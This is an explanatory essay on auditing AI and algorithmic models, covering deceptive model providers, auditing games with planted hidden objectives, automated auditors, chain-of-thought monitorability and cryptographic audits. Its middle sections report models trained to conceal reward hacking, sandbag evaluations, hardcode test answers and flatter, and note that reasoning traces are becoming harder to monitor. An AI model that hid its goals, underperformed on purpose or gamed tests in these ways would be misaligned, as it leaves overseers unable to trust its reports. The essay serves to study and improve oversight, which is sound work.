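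The rules may cover very few cases when a model uses many facts. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or cover at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where *d* is the number of facts. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with ten facts and less than one in a billion with twenty.

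Real data may be easier to deal with than these spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect that people can check anchors for tables with few columns, but they consider explanations of image models practically impossible to check in this way. Their analysis leaves out explanations based on Shapley values, a popular family that divides the credit for a prediction among the facts behind it. They propose giving the auditor more access to the model, so that the auditor could test as many invented cases within a rule's range as the budget allowed, instead of waiting for real customers who fall within it.

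### Hiding the auditor's questions

Even a true explanation of a simple model is useless if the firm shows the auditor better behaviour than its customers get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer of them, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

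A lender could cheat in much the same way by changing a few answers. Suppose an auditor tests 400 applicants, 200 from each of two groups, and the approval gap is one percentage point above the limit. Each false answer reduces the gap by half a point, so two are enough to pass. To catch this, the auditor can include a few applicants whose real results it already knows, for example from an ordinary customer account. But with only two false answers among 400, each known case has at most a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the lie.

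Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides the auditor's questions in a larger set. The auditor and the firm first agree on a long list of applicants. The firm runs its model on all of them and commits to the results with a cryptographic code, so it can't change them later. The auditor then uses private information retrieval to look up some of the results without revealing to the firm which ones. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

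The firm doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, so it has to falsify answers throughout the list. Godinot and colleagues calculated the consequences for a firm that wanted to hide half of its gap between two groups. They assumed that the list was twice as long as the set the auditor checked and that the auditor had 50 known cases.

| Data and groups | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden questions | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden questions |
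|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of false answers rises about fourfold because the list is twice as long and the firm erases the whole gap instead of half of it, in case the auditor draws an unfavourable sample. The chance of detection roughly doubles in many cases. It stays very low for the social media posts, where the original gap was small and one group made up only 8% of the data, so the firm needed few false answers to erase the gap.

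The protocol therefore makes cheating riskier but doesn't prevent it. The firm knows the full list and can still give better answers for everyone on it than for its other customers. The figures also assume a cautious firm. A firm that hid only half of the gap across the whole list would pass about half the time. It would falsify the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, so the auditor would be no more likely to catch it using the known cases. The auditor needs plenty of known cases and a list with enough people from the smaller group.

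The protocol works the same way for a simple scorecard and a complex neural network. The auditor must first establish that the model on the screen is the one customers get, and a transparent model does nothing to help with that.

### What people notice in a clear model

The mathematical results assume an auditor who makes perfect use of all the information. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how people use a transparent model. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The models used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

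People who saw a formula that used only two facts about an apartment were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors than those who saw only the predictions. For example, a formula that adds a large sum for each bathroom will price an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and someone busy following the arithmetic may not notice how odd the apartment is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded people.

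The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, while a professional auditor has more time, better software and a reason to be suspicious. Still, an auditor can guard against this mistake with very little effort. Before opening the lender's scorecard, the auditor can use software to pick out the most unusual applicants, then write down what a sensible lender would decide for each. Any large difference between those decisions and the model's is a good place to start.

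## What experiments on language models show about inside access

If the lender's model just adds up weighted facts, one truthful explanation can replace hundreds of tests. The large language model behind a chatbot has no such simple formula, so an auditor with inside access needs tools that turn its internal numbers into something a person can understand. Researchers have tested such tools by hiding faults in models and asking auditors to find them. The tools helped with some of these faults, but auditors usually found more by asking the model better questions.

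### The case for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out an early case against relying on outputs alone. A chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs matter. Those guesses can miss rare failures, such as a backdoor, misbehaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it.

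An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for an attack directly instead of by trial and error. The auditor can also train a copy a little further to check for dormant dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues separately argue that auditors should see the company's records, because knowing what data the company used and what its own tests found can help them choose more useful tests and trace a fault to its source.

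*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to output-only access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs show how the system would behave in practice, the same tests work on any kind of model, and the firm takes fewer risks than it would by exposing the model's internals. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

### Games with hidden faults

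In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in which they gave a model a hidden objective, then trained it to conceal the objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to reward. Three of the four investigating teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

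They also describe a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Output-only access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in this game. This is a good reason for auditors to ask for more access, because a sandbagging model could look harmless to an auditor who only counts how many hacking exercises it solves.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that skilled people can find a concealed objective, but not how much the model's internals, its training data and good questions each contributed. Four teams are too few to compare different kinds of access, and researchers can't repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer.

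### An automated auditor

Sheshadri, Marks and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into the program.

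Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. At first, many revealed the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers therefore trained half of each group to imitate evasive answers, and trained the rest with a tougher method that also penalised answers revealing the behaviour.

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. After each audit it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, since a company could easily dismiss a human auditor who reported ten possible faults if nine of them were wrong.

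| What the agent could use | Inside access needed? | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Chat and forced openings, in bulk | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and model-written user messages, in bulk | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and raw text completion, in bulk | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

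The three most successful tools all take the model out of its usual role. In the first, a forced opening, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My hidden goal is", and the model has to continue. In the second, the model writes what a user might say next, and in the third, it continues text with no conversation around it. These tools worked when a second AI model produced many varied prompts for the auditing agent, but made no difference when the agent had to think up every prompt itself.

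None of these three tools requires access to the model's internals, but an ordinary chat window doesn't provide them, so an auditor with output-only access should ask for them in the contract.

The inside tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder splits them into labelled features, such as "criticism of government". An activation oracle is a second model that answers questions about the activations. Steering changes the activations to push the model towards a behaviour such as honesty. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five inside tools and found that the average effect depended on how the team had trained the model.

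| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with inside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Also penalising confessions | Down 3.8 points |

The inside tools thus helped most with the models that were easiest to audit and worsened results on the hardest, the opposite of what an auditor would want. But no tool of either kind raised the success rate on the hardest models by more than 2.1 points.

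### Training data or internals

The agent never saw the training data, but some of its best results came from traces of that data in what the models wrote. Among models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits with raw text completion, probably because a model with no conversation to respond to tends to write text resembling those documents.

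Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the inside tools helped the agent find this. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and in 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations.

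These results suggest that a company might help an auditor more by giving access to its training data than to its weights. AuditBench didn't test this, however. A real chatbot's training data would also be much harder to search than a few thousand examples of one odd habit, and the auditor would still need some idea of what to look for.

### Why a useful clue may not help

In one case, an inside tool helped the agent find a model's bias against AI regulation, which appeared only when the model discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the tool showed features about AI governance and criticism of governments that indicated which subject to ask about. With the activation oracle, it succeeded in 14, though two of the output-only tools reached 15.

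However, a tool that revealed good evidence in a separate test often didn't help the agent find the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. On the model that cheated at programming, the sparse autoencoder gave the agent a clue by picking out features about the format of programming contests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the programs were real solutions.

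Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. In other audits it ignored the tool. When the agent had to run text completion itself, it didn't use it at all in two thirds of the audits.

A human specialist or a more capable agent might make better use of the same clues, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. For now, auditors should judge a tool by how many faults people or agents find with it, because impressive readings alone don't show that it works.

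### When a model can explain itself

A model's own explanations may give the auditor the same information that an inside tool is supposed to reveal. To account for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, much as the lender's model does. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models were trained to give true reasons for their decisions, a third to give false reasons, and a third to give none.

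An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict ninety others. When the model gave true reasons for its decisions, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that looks inside the model. When its reasons were false or missing, the best of these tools, which measure how strongly each fact affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mainly showed which facts the model had read. That is little help to the lender's auditor, who already knows that an applicant lives in the north of the city and needs to know whether the model refused the loan because of it.

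Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any inside tool can add. Let *I* be the information its output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's answers and reasons. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2).

Here *I* is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats of information. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and one that only repeats information already in the model's explanation can't raise it at all.

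*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides more evidence that models are easier to audit when their outputs mention their faults. An auditing agent looked for planted biases, and its success with output-only tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model's outputs mentioned the bias. The agent found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. A tool's success with one fault is therefore a poor guide to its success with another.

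### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which makes them partly transparent to an auditor. Anyone can read this reasoning without special tools, but it may omit or misstate what caused the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends searching it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the method might stop working as developers change their models.

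A model's visible reasoning can be a very good guide to where an auditor should look. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only what the model does. Developers usually have another AI read it, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An auditor could also use records of the reasoning after an incident to work out what the model was trying to do.

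OpenAI was still fairly optimistic in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. A few months later, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document for a new model, Astra, that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

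OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) attributes part of the difficulty of monitoring models' reasoning to ordinary progress. As models get better at predicting text, they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

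The UK AI Security Institute came to a similar view from its own tests. In May it had published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts and warned that auditing might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The developer that found the same trend had no commercial reason to exaggerate it.

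Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less useful, and the reasoning improved in all three. If the method also works on the largest commercial models, an auditor could reasonably ask a developer to use it.

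### Models that respond to who is asking

Some changes in a model's behaviour barely show in its written reasoning, including those Transluce found when it varied who seemed to be asking. Claude Code puts the user's email address where the model can read it, so the model may know who an auditor works for. In the main experiments of *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude tasks under 280 identities. A quarter belonged to well-known people in AI, and others belonged to ordinary members of the public.

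When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. The effects were larger for a few individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, so an auditor testing safeguards under her name might find the model more trusting than a stranger would.

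The effect extends beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when Askell seemed to be asking, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiments on Claude, the written reasoning referred to the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials, so an auditor who relied on that reasoning would almost never notice the change.

The researchers found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts. But many safety tests use made-up names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. An auditor can check for this without inside access by repeating some tests under the identities of several real people, with their permission.

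### Faults that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the fault with brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. Faults that develop gradually in a commercial chatbot may be more spread out, so tools that look inside the model could do worse on them than they did in these experiments.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Their software gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, including real users' requests, and another AI flags surprising answers. The software then changes one thing in the prompt at a time to see what makes the behaviour go away. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma model misread a short program that picks random numbers. After the software renamed two values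 from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent one of these conversations and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in plain language. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none improved the agent's predictions, and this held for agents from three different companies. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The plain-language descriptions clearly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

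A tool could fail this test and still point an auditor to the right topic, because predicting the effect of a known change is a different task from finding an unknown fault. The agents also could not alter the model's activations, which ruled out steering. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that success with planted faults will carry over to real ones. The alternative was also cheap: a full investigation using only prompts and answers cost about $1 to $2.

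The evidence so far gives an auditor little reason to start with the model's internals. An auditor with three weeks to examine a chatbot would do better to begin with broad automated tests, then use tools that inspect the internals on whatever looks suspicious, especially if the model gives no reasons or its reasons don't match its behaviour. The auditor should still negotiate access to the internals at the start, because a company may be less willing to grant it after the first bad finding.

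These experiments tested tools for reading and steering a model, but left out much of what Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have: attacks that use the model's internals, further training to reveal dormant abilities, and the company's own records. The records may be the most useful of these for deciding where to look. METR, for example, needed to know Anthropic's systems to find the gap in the company's monitoring, and reading a model's weights would not have helped.

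## What openness costs the firm, and how an auditor can look in confidence

A company's records can help an auditor decide where to look, but publishing them also helps the company's critics. A rival that keeps its records private may have a better reputation despite worse faults. Outsiders can only examine firms they have access to, so openness affects which firms get audited as well as what the auditor finds.

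### The companies an early audit named

In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's gender from photographs. They didn't need permission, because the companies sold access to the software online. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers published the results in February 2018 and named the companies.

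*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. By August 2018, their error rates had fallen by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points overall, and by between 17.7 and 30.4 points for darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate for these women was still about 17%, the highest of the three.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Their overall error rates, 8.7% and 6.6%, were within the range of the named companies' original rates. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, but being named seems to have made companies fix their products sooner.

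This was good for the public, but a company deciding how open to be could draw the wrong lesson. The three companies got bad publicity for products that anyone could test. A company that sold similar software only to police forces, under private contracts, would probably have avoided it.

### Why the open firm can look worse

Suppose an open lender has 5 faults and outsiders can find 80% of them, while a closed lender has 20 and outsiders can find 10%. Newspapers will report 4 faults at the open lender and 2 at the closed one. The open lender looks twice as bad, although it has a quarter as many faults. A legible model has the same disadvantage. A journalist can spot a suspicious weight for postcodes in a published scorecard, but the same bias in a secret neural network may never be reported.

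A firm that publishes its model may worry that customers will game it, as well as that rivals will learn its secrets. A borrower who learns that the lender favours owners of a certain phone can buy that phone. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, show that a firm can still gain by publishing. In their theory, an employer judges applicants by two facts. One, such as training, makes people better at the job. The other tends to go with talent but is very easy to copy.

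While the employer's formula is secret, talented applicants can rely on the second fact and train little. Once the employer publishes the formula, everyone copies the second fact, so talented applicants have to train more to stand out. The employer can no longer use the second fact to identify talent, but it may get better staff. It gains overall only under certain conditions, for example if training greatly improves people's work. In most of those cases the applicants lose, because they pay for the training.

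### How much AI companies disclose

AI companies seem to have found few reasons to be very open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 pieces of information, such as the sources of their training data and the results of their safety tests. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

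The test had become harder, which explains part of the fall. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

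A company that discloses nothing gets a low public score on an index like this, but the harm to the company seems modest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. The three companies with the highest scores sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than people who use a chatbot at home.

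Releasing a model's weights doesn't make a company open in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights but scored only 30 on average.

### Lower penalties for firms that speak up

An inspector can make openness less costly by going easier on firms that report their own faults. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that this need not encourage bad behaviour. Suppose an authority examines a share *p* of all firms and fines each offender it catches an amount *s*. An offender that stays silent expects to pay *p* × *s*. The authority can offer any firm that reports itself a certain but smaller fine,

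*r* = *p* × *s*,

and not examine it. Breaking the rule then costs as much as before on average, so no more firms will break it, and the authority has fewer firms to examine.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 lenders have unfair models, the fine is $1 million, and the authority examines 30% of lenders at $50,000 per examination. Without self-reporting, it pays $15 million for 300 examinations. With self-reporting, the 200 offenders each pay $300,000, and the authority examines 30% of the other 800, which takes 240 examinations and costs $12 million. It could instead keep doing 300 examinations and cover 37.5% of the lenders that didn't report themselves.

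If every lender behaves as the theory predicts, those that don't report are all innocent. The authority still has to examine some of them, because otherwise guilty lenders would have no reason to report.

The reduced fine has to be lower if examinations miss some faults. If an examiner notices an unfair model only 80% of the time, a lender that stays silent expects to pay $240,000, so the authority can't charge more than that when a lender reports itself. Publicity can also force the fine down. Suppose a lender loses another $200,000 in business when customers learn of the fault. Staying silent then costs the lender 30% of $1.2 million, or $360,000, on average. Reporting costs $200,000 plus the reduced fine, so the fine can be at most $160,000.

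If publicity costs the lender $500,000, staying silent costs it $450,000 on average, so it won't report even if the authority waives the fine. The authority could solve this by keeping the report confidential, but that would leave customers uninformed.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that firms may not know about their own violations, which is a particular problem for AI developers. They also think that actual penalty reductions for self-reporting are often too small. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations. A private insurer could similarly cover more of the cost of a fault that the company reported itself.

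### Choosing whom to audit

An inspector also has to decide how often to check different claims. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who may exaggerate to get a benefit or a loan. If a claim pays an amount *pay*, and a liar whom the inspector catches loses *pen*, then checking the claim with probability

(*pay* − *u*) / *pen*

leaves a liar with *u* on average.

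Suppose a hospital pays a chatbot company a bonus of $20,000 for claiming basic safety, $50,000 for good safety and $80,000 for excellent safety. A company caught lying loses $100,000. Even the least safe company can honestly earn $20,000, so the hospital should make sure lying doesn't earn more on average. It never has to check the lowest claim, but should check the middle one 30% of the time and the highest one 60% of the time, or slightly more often so that honesty earns more than lying.

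The inspector should therefore focus on the claims that earn companies the most money, regardless of whose documents are easiest to read. For the same reason, if buyers pay a company that says nothing about its safety as much as one that claims good safety, the inspector should check both equally often.

Das and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, the inspector gains nothing by waiting to see everyone's claims before setting these rates. One assumption is that no single applicant can noticeably change the overall mix of claims, which is reasonable for thousands of lenders but not for a dozen chatbot developers.

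An auditor who sets inspection rates in advance can also announce them. Lin, Ding and colleagues (*Governing AI Forgetting*, 2026) study auditors who check whether companies have removed people's data from trained models on request. They prove that auditing is more cost-effective when the auditor discloses how intensively it will inspect, and in their experiments both the auditor and the company did better with disclosure. A company may doubt that an auditor with a secret plan will pay for many inspections, and a public commitment is easier to believe. The auditor should still keep the individual tests secret.

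### One inspector and two lenders

Suppose an inspector can examine only one of two lenders this year, one open and one closed. Each lender could save $300,000 by skipping its fairness checks but would lose $500,000 if anyone found out, so it keeps the checks only if the chance of discovery is at least 60%. Without an inspection, outside researchers would discover skipped checks half the time at the open lender, by reading its published records, and never at the closed one. An inspection would always reveal them.

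If the inspector visits the open lender with probability *p*, the chance of discovery there is 0.5 + 0.5*p*. At the closed lender, it equals the chance of a visit.

| How the inspector chooses | Chance of a visit: open, closed | Chance of discovery: open, closed | Who keeps up the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes where faults are easiest to see | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | Only the open lender |
| Tosses a coin | 50%, 50% | 75%, 50% | Only the open lender |
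| Favours the closed lender | 30%, 70% | 65%, 70% | Both |

Visiting the closed lender more often also rewards openness. If a visit takes up $100,000 of staff time, the open lender pays $100,000 a year under the first rule and the closed one pays nothing. Under the last rule, the open lender pays $30,000 a year on average and the closed one pays $70,000. But the inspector still has to visit the open lender sometimes, because public records alone give only a 50% chance of discovery.

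The closed lender may also keep such poor records that the inspector sometimes misses the problem. If a visit there reveals it 80% of the time, the inspector has to go there at least 75% of the time, which leaves just enough visits for the open lender. If a visit reveals it only 70% of the time, one inspection a year can't keep both lenders honest.

A voluntary auditor can't insist on visiting the closed lender at all, so this rule would need insurers or large customers to back it.

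### Showing the auditor more than the public

A firm can show its records to an auditor without making them available to everyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, and that they should read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. For example, two specialists might read how a chatbot company trains its models, while the report's writers see only the specialists' conclusions. A rival that later hired one of the writers would learn little. But the writers have to trust the specialists, so the specialists should reach their conclusions separately before comparing them.

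For material too sensitive to share even this way, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI summarise or analyse it. An AI could read managers' emails and give the auditor only a count of how often they overruled the safety team. The auditor should first test this AI on documents with known contents, since a poor summary could leave out the most important message.

A secure enclave relies on hardware instead: it is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits that run safety tests inside one. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the tests, and the hardware produces a signed record of which model ran under which conditions. Outsiders can use this record to confirm that nobody altered the results, without having to trust the auditor's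 computers or staff. Both the company's weights and the auditor's questions can stay secret.

Everyone still has to trust the maker of the hardware. The signed record covers only the model in the enclave, so customers would need a similar record from the service they use to know that it runs the same model.

### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*). For example, a lender could prove that its approval gap is below 5 percentage points while keeping its model and its applicants' data secret.

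*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) sets out a protocol called ZkAudit. For the lender, it would work like this:

1. The lender computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its training data and another of its model's weights, and publishes both. Nobody can work out the data or weights from the fingerprints, but if the lender changes either, the fingerprint no longer matches.
2. The lender proves that training on those data, in a fixed order and from a random or public starting point, produces those weights.
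3. The auditor sends a question in the form of a calculation on the data and weights, such as the gap in approval rates between the north and south of the city.
4. The lender does the calculation and sends back the answer, with a proof that it used the data and weights behind the fingerprints.
5. The auditor checks the proof. The auditor learns the answer and nothing else about the data or the model.

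The auditor can check a long calculation quickly because a computer can turn it into a claim that two curves are identical. If the lender's answer is false, the curves differ. Two different curves whose formulas contain no power higher than *x*¹⁰⁰⁰ meet at 1,000 points at most. If the auditor compares them at one point, chosen at random from 10¹⁸ possibilities, the chance of missing the false answer is at most one in 10¹⁵. Real systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and add random numbers to hide the weights.

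The time needed to produce a proof depends on the question and the size of the model. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system built for fairness questions, which took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. It saved time by calculating fairness from the weights and summary figures about the applicants instead of running the model on each applicant.

Proofs about large language models were far too slow until recently. According to *DiFR* (2025), the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described the computation as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

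By November that judgement was out of date. According to *Sable* (2026), a system called FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter in use, compared with 30.2 trillionths for zkLLM. FlashProve ran on a newer chip, which accounts for some of the difference.

Suppose an auditor wants proofs for 10,000 test prompts of 1,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. One chip would need about six and a half days at FlashProve's rate and almost a year at zkLLM's. The auditor has much less work than the company. In a test of zkLLM on a smaller model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

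The second step of ZkAudit, proving how the company trained the model, is still the hardest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that training is orders of magnitude more complex than running a finished model and often involves randomness. Proofs of fair training exist for decision trees, but a chatbot company might have to skip the training proof. The auditor then couldn't be sure that the company had trained its model on the data behind the fingerprint.

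Proofs could also help customers check that a company hasn't switched models after the audit. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way for commercial chatbot services to fix a model's weights when they publish it and then prove that each answer came from those weights. This takes about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 3.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters, which is a small expense for a large developer.

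### What a valid proof can't settle

A valid proof doesn't show that the auditor asked the right question. The lender could prove that it approves applicants from the north and south equally often and still refuse nearly everyone over 60. A proof also covers only one model, so it can't rule out faults elsewhere in the company.

The data may be wrong too. ZkAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. If the tampering happened before the lender computed the fingerprint, every later proof would still be valid. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare a sample of the data with the original loan files, which means going back to the lender's office.

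The answers can also reveal secrets. An auditor free to ask anything could ask for the model's weights one at a time. The lender and the auditor must therefore agree on which questions are allowed, and the lender may use this to exclude questions it would rather not answer.

Proofs are therefore most useful once an auditor knows what to ask. An auditor could spend the first few weeks on site working out which questions matter, then ask for new proofs after each major update. Scaramuzza and colleagues also find that full zero-knowledge audits are best suited to checks on request.
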